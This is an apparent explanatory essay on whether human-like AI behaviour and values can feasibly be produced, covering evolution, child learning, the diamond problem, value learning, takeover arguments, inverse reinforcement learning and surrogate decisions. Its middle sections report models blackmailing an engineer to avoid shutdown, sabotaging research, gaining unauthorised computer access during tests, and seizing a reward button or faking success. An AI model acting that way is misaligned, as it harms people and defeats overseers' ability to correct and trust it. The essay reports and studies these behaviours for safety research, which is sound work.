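Evolution found a program for human behaviour, so its success may be evidence about how hard the search is. Van Rooij and colleagues mention evolution only in passing in their main text, as a subject on which claims can be tested with complexity theory. Guerzhoy uses it as an existence proof. Suppose that organisms capable of human-level language arose by a physical process, and that producing them is intractable unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions. Then either such problems do have fast solutions, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt computer science's standard assumption that no fast solutions exist than believe in such a coincidence.

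Guerzhoy's earlier objection provides a less drastic way out. NP-hardness is about the worst cases, and evolution did not have to solve those. It needed to find only one kind of organism, and it had no fixed target, because human behaviour became the standard of comparison only after humans had evolved.

Evolution's search was nevertheless enormous. In a 2020 report on forecasting AI, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated that the nervous systems of all our evolutionary ancestors and their contemporaries performed roughly 10⁴¹ operations. That is 10¹⁵ times as many as in a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which is large by recent standards. But 10⁴¹ operations is tiny compared with what an exhaustive search would need. At one operation per program, they would cover every program up to about 135 bits long, or 17 typed characters. The human genome contains about 6 billion bits,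 though much of it probably has no function. Evolution must therefore have relied on structure in the problem, mainly that small changes to an organism sometimes bring small improvements, which natural selection preserves.

This is some evidence that the search for intelligence is much easier than the worst case. A selection effect, which Guerzhoy also mentions, makes the evidence weaker than it looks. Only a planet where the search succeeded can have anyone to ask the question, so we would observe a success here even if evolution had failed almost everywhere else. Evolution's search also took a planet hundreds of millions of years, so its success does not show that a company can finish one in months. But engineers do not need to repeat that search, because they can learn from records of human behaviour, which evolution did not have.

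### Children and language models

Children are better evidence, because they learn to behave like the people around them within a few years. Languages also have to be learnable, because a language that children could not pick up would soon have no speakers.

Van Rooij and colleagues let Ingenia use any method at all, and they grant that cognition is computation. One permitted method would be to simulate a newborn's brain and bring it up among people. On their own assumptions, this should produce human-like behaviour in about the time and with about the experience of a childhood. Tractability concerns how quickly the effort grows as situations become more complex, and a childhood is just one case, but it is the case that matters for building a human-level AI. Children thus show that a learner that starts in the right state can feasibly learn human behaviour, but not how an engineer could find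 that state, which evolution took a very long time to produce.

The newborn's advantage shows up in the amount of language each learner needs.

| Learner | Language input |
|---|---|
| Child, by about age 13 | up to about 100 million words |
| Model in the larger text track of the BabyLM Challenge | 100 million words, with at most ten passes over them since 2025 |
| Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024 | about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words |

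Llama 3's training data contained around 100,000 times as much language as a child receives. In 2023, researchers started the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition to find out how much a model can learn from a child-sized amount. The 2024 winner was GPT-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel of the University of Oslo. On pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, it picked the right one about 86% of the time, while individual people score about 89%. On a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, it scored about 58%, where guessing would score 50%.

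So a network with no evolved aptitude for language can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. It learns far less about the world those words describe, unsurprisingly, since children also learn by seeing and handling things and by asking questions. The small models have their own advantage, because they can train on the same text repeatedly.

The ratio of 100,000 is a good measure of how much text current methods use, but because of evolution it doesn't reliably show how much better a child's learning algorithm is. A child's brain comes with biases selected over hundreds of millions of years, and a count of words leaves that experience out. The genome is too small to contain detailed knowledge of the world, and it cannot contain any particular language, since a baby can learn whichever one it hears. But its 6 billion bits amount to about 750 megabytes, slightly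 more than the text of 100 million English words. Even if only a small part of that shapes how the brain learns, it could greatly reduce the data a child needs. Language models also benefit from earlier selection, because engineers chose their architecture and training methods after decades of trial and error.

### What AI systems add in 2026

A child shows that a brain can learn human behaviour, but nobody knows how to build a brain. Present AI systems are a second existence proof, and a more useful one for engineers, because people made them by training on data in a feasible amount of time. A relevant test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, in which players must work out the rules and the aim for themselves. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored below 1%. In November 2026, OpenAI's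 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

Such results do not refute the theorem, which remains true of arbitrary distributions, but they do count against the conclusion that performance cannot scale up to new and more complex situations. The paper's claim about existing systems is even harder to defend because its standard is so low. Van Rooij and colleagues write that these systems fail to meet it, which would mean that they choose human-like behaviour at most negligibly better than chance. A random string of letters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, whereas a language model's reply usually is. Models might still do no better than chance on much longer situations, since the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, but in that case it implies nothing about how they perform on the situations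 people actually meet.

The claim that AI systems differ from people is much better supported. An AI system can solve a game without playing it as a person would, and people did not need an adapted setup. GPT-5 was similarly uneven in Sultan and colleagues' halting test, where its verdicts were much better than its proofs. Rigorous testing keeps finding such differences, as van Rooij and colleagues predicted. But the differences do not imply that the abilities are fake, and a machine can be as capable as a person without making the mistakes a person would.

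Their advice to cognitive scientists does not depend on the theorem. They reject what they call makeism, the belief that building a mind is enough to explain one. Many algorithms can sort a list, and the sorted list does not reveal which one produced it. Van Rooij and Guest add the example of tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them. A model that behaved exactly like a person in every test could still work differently inside, so psychologists would have to study how both the model and people work before treating the model as a theory of the human mind.

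## How people come to value things without a specification

Even a machine that can do what people do needs a goal. One way to provide it is value specification, which means stating the goal precisely enough for a machine to pursue it. Nobody does this for a child, yet people grow up to care about their families, football clubs and jewellery, which no gene defines and few parents could define. Critics of value specification use this as an existence proof, and it does show that a mind can acquire values nobody wrote down. But a designer also wants to choose which values an AI acquires, and human development is less encouraging evidence that this can be done without a specification.

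### A computer that should make diamond

Nate Soares used a deliberately simple case, the diamond problem, in *MIRI's Approach*. A programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter, an internet connection and some robotic factories and laboratories, and must make the universe contain as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Soares did not know how to write the program, even though the goal has a short definition and avoids every dispute about what is good for people.

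The program would have to model the world from its observations, predict the result of each possible plan, and carry out the plan that leads to the most diamond. To compare plans, it has to count the diamond in each predicted world. Suppose the programmer writes a routine that finds carbon atoms in a model based on Newton's physics. The program later discovers quantum mechanics and switches to a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, with no entry labelled "carbon". The routine might then find no diamond, or it might pick out some other pattern that resembles the old entry. Soares wanted a goal that would keep referring to the same material however much the program's model of physics changed.

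A reward signal would be easier to identify in the program's world model than diamond, but the program would then pursue the signal instead of diamond. Suppose a supervisor pressed a button whenever the program did something useful for making diamond, and the program chose whatever actions it expected to bring the most presses. The programmers would have to identify only the button's signal, which they could do by hand. But the program would make diamond only while that was the best way to get presses. Fake diamond that convinced the supervisor would bring just as many, and seizing the button would bring more. Soares added that a supervisor much less intelligent than the machine could not always provide a signal that led to correct behaviour.

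### The argument from people who like diamonds

Jacob Cannell, who had questioned Soares's assumption of unlimited computing power, also denied that diamond was a simple goal. He argued that a diamond is a pattern in a mind and depends on that mind's model of the world, so the programmer would have to transfer much of that model to the machine before stating the goal. Children do not need such a transfer. Cannell wrote that DNA has no room for an adult's full set of values, and that an infant could not use them anyway because it does not yet know about the things they refer to. Evolution had approximately solved this problem, so he wanted a machine's values to grow along with its knowledge.

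In 2022 the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope turned this idea into advice about choosing research problems. They pointed out that the diamond problem may have no neat solution, and that a trick for making AIXI-tl value diamonds might be useless for other designs. But some people do care about diamonds, so some process must produce minds that care about them. Turner and Pope recommended studying this process first, because the question of how it works is guaranteed to have an answer. Turner hoped to understand it well enough to build a machine that made diamonds, and then to adjust the process so that the machine pressed green buttons instead.

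Their claim was about where to look for evidence, and they did not infer that what works for people will work for AI. One critic replied that a change in a machine's model of the world could clearly break its goal, and that researchers sometimes need a formal model to experiment with, even an unrealistic one. That is fair, and researchers can both study people and experiment with formal models.

The history of diamonds supports Turner and Pope up to a point. In 1797 the English chemist Smithson Tennant burned diamonds and showed that they consist of carbon, like charcoal. People who treasured their diamonds did not have to redefine what they wanted then, or when physicists later rewrote the theory of the atom. Human goals can therefore survive large changes in physical theory without being formally defined.

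But diamond lovers do not try to fill the universe with diamond, so we can learn little from them about how well a goal holds up when a machine pursues it to the limit. Their idea of diamond was also less settled than it looked. General Electric made diamonds in a laboratory in 1954, and such stones meet Soares's definition. Some buyers now accept them, while others insist on a stone from the ground. Both groups can reasonably claim to value what people valued in 1950, because nobody then had needed to decide whether a laboratory stone counted.

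### Why genes cannot point to a diamond

Turner argued, also in 2022, that even a much larger genome would have trouble encoding adult values. People learn the concept of a diamond, and the brain stores it in connections between neurons that form differently in each person. The genes are in place at conception, before any of those connections exist. For genes to make someone value diamonds directly, they would have to include a way to find the concept wherever it ended up. An engineer would face the same difficulty if she had to mark the part of a neural network that would later represent dogs before training began. The brain's flexibility makes the concept even harder to find, since areas of the cortex that usually process vision respond to touch and sound in people blind from birth.

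Genes can more easily hardwire reactions to signals that arrive in predictable places, such as sweetness on the tongue. Turner concluded that people must develop most of their values by learning from crude rewards like these. If so, AI designers may gain more from finding out how simple rewards produce particular values than from perfecting a reward.

Soon after hatching, a gosling attaches to the first large moving thing it sees, usually its mother, and follows it from then on. The genes need to provide only a rough cue and a sensitive period. This works well in the surroundings that evolution relied on, but elsewhere the gosling can attach to the wrong thing. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz got goslings to follow him by being there when they hatched.

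Genes can also make some values much easier to learn than others. In 1989 the psychologists Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed laboratory-raised monkeys videos of other monkeys reacting with fear. The viewers learned to fear toy snakes, but they did not learn to fear flowers from videos edited to show the same reaction. Turner's argument allows for such biases because it rules out only the direct encoding of a learned concept. An engineer who copied the learning process but left out the biases might get very different results.

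On Turner's account, a learner need not come to want the reward that trains it. AIXI seeks reward by definition, but a person's rewards shape habits and attachments that then guide behaviour by themselves. Most parents would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed their child. Similarly, a machine rewarded for making diamonds might come to care about diamonds and not about the button its supervisor presses to reward it.

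Parents show that this is possible, but the example should also worry a designer. Someone who had built those parents to seek pleasure would consider their refusal a malfunction. If a learner can come to value something other than its reward, it is harder to predict what it will pursue. A machine trained on diamonds might care about diamonds, the button, or something else that happened to accompany the reward.

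### Kindness between unequals

A second critic of Turner and Pope argued that people treat each other well partly because they are roughly equal in power. A healthy person has reason to support care for the sick, since she may fall ill herself. A machine that expected to always be the stronger party would have no such reason. The critic doubted that a human would turn out kind after holding all the power since birth and learning to settle every dispute by destroying the opponent.

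Others in the discussion replied that parents have enormous power over small children and usually love them, and that some people care about animals enough to stop eating them. Humans can therefore care about those with far less power, but they also kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, so such concern is not typical. Pope answered that nobody knows exactly why some people care about animals, and that until someone does, nobody can conclude that the process would fail in a machine, though the same reasoning also rules out concluding that it would succeed.

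Innate social drives may be a large part of the explanation. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of a hypothetical "brain-like" AI, treats them as a possible starting point for alignment in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He reasons that if people can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like machines probably can too. Such machines would need good social motives, and he writes that finding the code to produce them is an unsolved problem.

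Psychopathy suggests that innate drives matter. By strict clinical measures, it affects about one adult in a hundred. People with psychopathy can usually say what is right and wrong, and many grew up in ordinary families, but they feel little concern for others. So a normal upbringing does not reliably produce kindness in a mind that responds to it differently, and raising a machine like a child might fail for the same reason. Language models have no innate human drives, but they learn from text written by people who had them, which may be a partial substitute.

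### One person in a thousand

People differ widely in how much they care about others, and Pope argued that this makes them a good model for a machine that has to be reliable. If whatever produces caring could not be pushed any further, people would hardly differ in how much they care, according to Pope. Each bit of selection halves a group of candidates, so the most caring person in a thousand is only about ten bits of selection from the average (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Cannell had proposed something similar for machines, starting with a hundred childlike AIs and copying the safest designs as the population grew. Picking the best of a hundred takes between six and seven bits.

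The ten bits measure how rare such a person is, not how much more she cares or how hard it would be to build a machine like her. Suppose caring follows a bell curve, as height roughly does. The top person in 1,000 would then be, on average, 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Ten more bits would pick out the top person in a million, who would be only about 1.6 standard deviations higher.

Selection also requires a way to measure caring. If a test's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with how much people care, the top scorer in 1,000 will on average be only 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in caring. Some people will score high because they are good at seeming kind, and a capable machine might be good at that too.

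Pope's argument also assumes that people differ because of something a designer could adjust, and that adjusting it would still work outside the human range. He pointed out that no bird can lift a ton, although the principles behind its wings also work for much larger aircraft. But engineers could build those aircraft because they had learned how wings produce lift, and nobody has a comparable theory of kindness. Many traits do not extend far beyond their natural range. For example, no amount of selection among people would find someone ten metres tall. The least caring person in a thousand is also as few bits from the average as the most caring one.

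### What evolution selected for

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a gloomier lesson from human origins in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured genes only for how well they spread, but it produced people who want sex, sweet food and company, rather than people who want to spread their genes as widely as possible, because in the past these desires usually led to descendants. When contraception let people have sex without having children, most still wanted sex but didn't try to have as many children as they could. Similarly, a company that selects an AI for good behaviour in training might get one that wants something else, which led to good behaviour only under the conditions of training.

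Turner and Pope's side replied that evolution shaped human values only indirectly, by setting up a learning process that produces each person's values during their lifetime. On this view, a trained AI is less like a species than like a child, whose behaviour adults can watch and correct as it learns. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who reviewed the book's argument in a November 2025 essay, points to another difference. Evolution could not have made humans desire genetic fitness itself, because until recently no human had that concept. A language model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from human writing early in its training, so developers can aim for those concepts when they shape its motives. Carlsmith grants that a machine can understand honesty without caring about it.

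These replies weaken the comparison with evolution considerably, but they do not remove the worry, because parents also often fail to pass on the values they intend. They have the right concepts, watch their children closely for years and correct them often, yet some children still reject what their parents hoped to teach.

### Teaching a model the reasons

Language models now provide direct evidence about how values form without a full specification. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that, in fictional dilemmas, leading models sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training such behavior out of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in scenarios that invited it to do so.

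| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | at most about 1% |

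The first set of examples showed the right conduct in situations much like the test, but training on them made little difference. For the next set, the researchers told the model to think carefully about its ethics and values while it wrote its answers, then deleted these instructions before training on the results. The model learned far more from answers that included the reasoning.

Training on the advice was even more efficient, although the model only advised other people and faced no temptation itself. Claude had revised each answer in this set to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this revision, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. Training on advice also improved the model's results in a broader audit of its behaviour, while training on temptations like those in the test did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such temptations,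 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from earlier training data, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers therefore generated stories in which AIs behave well. In one experiment, training on these stories and documents about the constitution cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations in which the AI set healthy boundaries or stayed calm.

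This resembles a moral education in which stories and reasons have more effect than drill, and it supports Cannell's expectation that a learner can extend its values to new cases along with its knowledge. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out situations in which Claude would do serious harm, and they do not believe these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. The model also answered differently when asked what it believed than when asked what Claude believes, so it had not fully taken on the character they were teaching.

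### Values that stay narrow or arrive uninvited

*Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI in which he calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. As machines get smarter, they face situations less and less like their training, and what they learned may not carry over. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

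In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during security tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards for the tests, and a misconfiguration gave them internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a similar one at the UK AI Security Institute, partly to poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The last two are common in people.

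Models can also pick up values that nobody meant to teach. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had acquired several unwanted traits after training on example answers written by another model. These included confusion about the date and a readiness to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Deleting some small sets of questions from the training data did not remove these two traits, but having a different model answer those questions did. Engels and Nanda do not know which features of the examples carried the traits. Children also absorb attitudes their parents never meant to pass on, so the process may be quite human-like, but that similarity does little to help developers control it.

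Prospects are better for failures that researchers can already measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten such failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. This is compatible with Lindsey's assessment, because each of the ten failures already had public tests, whereas good character also has to hold in situations nobody has written a test for.

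### Whether anyone needs a complete list

Despite their pessimism, Yudkowsky and Soares do not require designers to write down every human value. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, calls it "a ridiculously doomed endeavor" to identify every desire and fix its weight for all time. They write that designers could in principle build a machine that works out what people are trying to achieve and aims at that, though they consider this far beyond present training methods. Claude's constitution already relies on something similar on a smaller scale. It describes good conduct in ordinary language and leaves the model to supply the meaning of the words.

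A complete specification seems unnecessary, and the human example is good evidence for this. The remaining disagreement is about how much a mistake would matter. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty, which works out the best possible day and repeats it forever. They do not expect this to happen, because engineers who could get that close could probably also stop the machine before it finished. The example shows that a set of values can be almost entirely human and still produce a terrible outcome.

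They make the same point about a machine that cares a little about "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might enforce the moral views of the 2020s for thousands of years, or decide that nematode worms are people and build a paradise for them. Listeners seldom think of such readings because they share so many assumptions with the speaker. People rely on these assumptions in place of a specification, but a machine could follow the wording without having all of them. Current language models understand such phrases much as people do, so the greater uncertainty is whether the models will act on that understanding when they have far more power.

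### How human-like safe motives must be

A much stronger claim is that human-like training will be enough to make powerful AI safe. Carlsmith rejects one argument against this claim, that a machine with even slightly alien motives must be disastrous. He accepts that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong values could ruin the future, and thinks today's methods are unfit for building a machine people could trust with that much control. But he thinks developers should aim for something easier, a machine that follows instructions safely. Such a machine needs motives that make it refuse to seize power or escape control in the situations it actually meets. Image classifiers work in partly alien ways, and pictures that would fool no human can fool them, but many are reliable enough for practical use.

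Carlsmith also disputes the inference that a machine that wants more will try to take over. In his framework, whether it tries depends on how satisfied it is with its best legitimate option, how averse it is to the means of taking power, how much it fears failure and how much it wants what power would bring. Many people would like more money but do not rob banks, because they are fairly content, think robbery is wrong and expect to be caught. Some of that restraint comes from locks and police, and Carlsmith likewise wants developers to limit what a machine can do. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have so many ways of winning that fear of failure would hardly matter. Carlsmith's argument is therefore most convincing for machines of intermediate ability, which are his main concern.

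Even for these, he grants that alien motives would make a machine's behaviour in new situations harder to predict. A machine that refuses to lie might also find a way to take power without lying. He thinks relying on alien motives in machines smarter than people is extremely dangerous, and if developers have to do so at first, he wants them to move quickly to another arrangement.

Giving an AI more human motives would not necessarily make it safe. Carlsmith notes that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, whereas he wants machines to accept shutdown and changes to their values. He adds that the standard argument for expecting an AI takeover applies about equally well to a machine with perfect long-term values, since it would also have reason to take control. People with ordinary values have often abused power when nobody could stop them, and it is usually other people who restrain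 them. Human-like training could reproduce a person's values perfectly without reproducing that restraint.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models fairly well aligned. He compares what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each want if they knew much more and had reflected much more. He finds it a close call and says he would probably choose Claude, but he remains very worried about future systems. Matching a median human is impressive for a language model, but it is a low standard for a machine that could take control, since few people would trust a median human with that much power.

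## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Designers who cannot state what people want could build a machine that works it out by watching what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning takes this approach, searching for the reward behind observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that earns a given reward. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any behaviour fits every possible reward, and argued that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. People work out one another's wishes every day, so they must be relying on something besides observed behaviour and a preference for simplicity.

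### Planners and rewards

A host offers a guest coffee, and she asks for tea. The obvious explanation is that she likes tea better. Armstrong and Mindermann divide every such explanation into two parts. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a number, which is higher the more the person wants it. A planner p turns these wants into actions, and it includes all her habits, biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy π, a complete list of what she would do in every situation:

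p(R) = π

An observer sees only the policy, and very different pairs of planner and reward can produce it.

| How the guest chooses | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the drink she wants more | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Takes the drink she wants less | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Takes tea out of habit and has no preference | 0 | 0 | Tea |
| Wants coffee but copies the last person, who had tea | 0 | 1 | Tea |

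Watching the guest for longer does not show which explanation is right. If she takes coffee on Sundays, she may have no preferences and a more complicated habit, or she may dislike coffee on Sundays and act against her own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows her whole policy π from the start. Every reward function still fits, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces π anyway. Asking her what she wants doesn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour, and someone who always acted against her own wishes might misreport them too.

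This matters for a machine meant to help her. Suppose a robot must serve her one drink, and rewards run from −1 to 1. If it always serves tea, she could lose 2 points, because she may love coffee and hate tea. If it tosses a coin, she loses 1 point on average in the worst case, and no other rule has a better worst case. More generally, if a machine knows nothing about the reward, then whatever it does, its loss under some possible reward is at least half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

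### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann, like Solomonoff, measure simplicity by program length. The simplicity of a planner-reward pair depends on the shortest program that outputs it.

No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself, because applying p to R gives the policy. The guest with no preferences comes very close to this minimum, since her program is the policy plus a short instruction to follow it and want nothing. A guest whose only wish is to do whatever the policy prescribes, and who always does what she wishes, also comes close.

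Simplicity also can't be used to tell a sensible explanation from its exact opposite, because the programs for the two are about equally long. A programmer can turn the guest who wants tea into the guest who defeats her own wishes by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner look for the lowest number instead of the highest.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the empty ones. They cite an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The policy already contains those prices, but a sensible explanation must also state how much of each price was a mistake, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Each yes-or-no judgement that the behaviour leaves open adds about one bit to the program.

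They do not prove this last step, and it is the weakest part of the argument. One critic replied that people may really have wants and biases, and if so, the sensible pair could be the shortest way to produce their behaviour. The critic added that the same reasoning would be a problem for physics. A theory in which the universe began empty and a law of nature lists every later event also fits all the data, yet few people think this stops physicists from finding the real laws.

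That is a good objection to the claim about length, but it does not address the reversed pair. A physicist who only wants predictions can accept two theories that predict the same events, but the robot has to choose between its two explanations of the guest's behaviour because they would lead it to serve different drinks.

### What people assume about one another

People learn what others want, at least roughly, and often agree about it, even though the theorem applies to them as much as to any machine. The theorem therefore does not show that no machine could learn what people want. It does imply that people cannot be inferring wishes from behaviour alone, so the task cannot require this. Armstrong and Mindermann draw the same conclusion, writing that people "must be using shared priors, beyond simplicity". They call these priors normative assumptions, and include among them beliefs about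 what people are likely to want and about what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

People rely on these assumptions instead. A host, for example, assumes that guests usually ask for what they like, and that a guest in a hurry may pick up the wrong cup. By the age of five, according to research that Liu and Spelke (2016) summarise, children work out what others believe and want by assuming that people plan their actions to get the most benefit.

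A single number can carry much of the assumption. Many researchers suppose that people choose better options more often but not always, so that

P(tea) = e^(β × R(tea)) / (e^(β × R(tea)) + e^(β × R(coffee))).

The number β measures how reliably people choose what they want. Suppose the host thinks it equally likely that the guest wants tea (reward 1 for tea, 0 for coffee) or wants coffee (the reverse), and sets β to 2. After the guest takes tea once, the host should be 88% sure that she wants tea, and after three times 99.8% sure. If β is −2, meaning that people tend to choose what they don't want, the host should be 99.8% sure after the same three choices that she wants coffee. However many times the guest takes tea, the host can't learn from her choices whether β is positive, and everyone assumes that it is.

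People do not share all their assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A designer who wants to copy human assumptions therefore has to decide whose to copy.

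Armstrong and Mindermann answer that designers must supply some simple normative assumptions, after which a machine could perhaps infer the rest from enough data. They leave open which assumptions to use, but illustrate one approach with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob, who has been playing very confidently, can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. Alice calls, so they compare hands and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. Her call fits either explanation, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

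Alice's reasoning would show what she wants. If she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are below one half, she wants Bob to win. But to follow her reasoning, an observer would have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and nobody can read a brain that well.

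### How well people judge goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people infer goals by running a model of planning backwards. Their participants watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze. The model calculates

P(goal | actions, maze) ∝ P(actions | goal, maze) × P(goal | maze),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the probability of each action depends on its value to the alien, as in the formula for tea. Suppose a wall has a gap that leads straight to B, and the alien walks around the wall. An alien that wanted B would probably have gone through the gap, so B becomes less likely. People made the same inference.

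The researchers compared the model with a rule of thumb that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards. The figures are correlations with people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Participants | Best planning model | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the goal during the walk | 16 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Judge an earlier goal after seeing more of the walk | 16 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
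| Predict the path from a new starting point | 23 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The planning model's advantage is large only in the third task, where the alien might make a detour to visit some place on the way. The version of the model that lets goals change did best in the first two tasks, while the version that allows for intermediate stops did best in the third but scored only 0.58 in the second. Every version also starts with some of the assumptions that the theorem calls for, such as that aliens dislike long walks and that their steps take them where they intend. The results measure how closely the model matches people, not whether either was right about what anyone wanted.

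Later experiments extended the method to new tasks and found that people make richer assumptions about mistakes. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) showed 18 people animations of a character trying to collect a gem from behind locked doors with single-use keys. In one animation, the character used up a key on the first of two doors and could no longer get through the second. People recognised which gem it wanted as soon as it opened the first door, even though they could see that it would fail. The older model, which plans perfectly and allows only for random slips, began to favour a different gem that was still within reach. Of the models tested, one that plans only a few steps ahead and sometimes slips had the highest overall correlation with people's judgements (0.87), though it did slightly worse than the older model when the character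 made only slips.

*Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) found something similar in a task about making items. As the task became more complex, a model that assumed perfect planning matched people's inferences less and less well, while a model that assumed limited planning continued to match them. People therefore seem to assume that others have limits like their own, which is sensible when the others are people but may not be when they are machines.

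### Relatives at the bedside

Medicine provides a harder test, because doctors often need to know what an unconscious patient would want. They usually ask a surrogate, most often a close relative. To measure how accurate surrogates are, researchers describe hypothetical illnesses to patients who can still answer and ask which treatments they would accept. Each surrogate separately predicts the patient's answers.

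*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. Those chosen by the patient did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help. A 2024 review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports similar accuracy, with a median agreement of 71% and half of the results between 64% and 75%. One small study in that review did find surrogates considerably more accurate after prior discussion, but *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, cites research suggesting that talking may make little difference.

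Even surrogates' correct predictions may depend little on knowing the patient. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested a simple rule based on surveys of Americans, which predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. On the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Surrogates may know things that the rule leaves out, but if so, their other errors cancelled the benefit.

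A 2013 study of 200 patient-surrogate pairs, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, shows how shared assumptions can be mistaken for personal knowledge. Surrogates were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so answering "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.18 for this question and −0.02 for one about joining a certain kind of clinical trial.

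Surrogates may also substitute their own preferences when they don't know their partner's. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020) found that surrogates believed in following their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. It suggests that some errors come from differences in how much risk each partner would accept.

These questions are difficult, and people probably do much better on easier ones, such as who wants tea. Shalowitz and his co-authors warn, however, that accuracy could be lower in practice than in the studies, because relatives at a bedside are under stress. The results suggest that shared assumptions are a good guide to someone's wishes when most people want the same thing, but a much worse one when that person's wishes are unusual.

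### What language models change

Language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people describe one another's wishes and mistakes, so they can pick up many of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought designers would have to supply. This is compatible with the theorem, because the assumptions still come from people. The model learns what people would say the guest wants, so its inferences are only as reliable as people's judgments.

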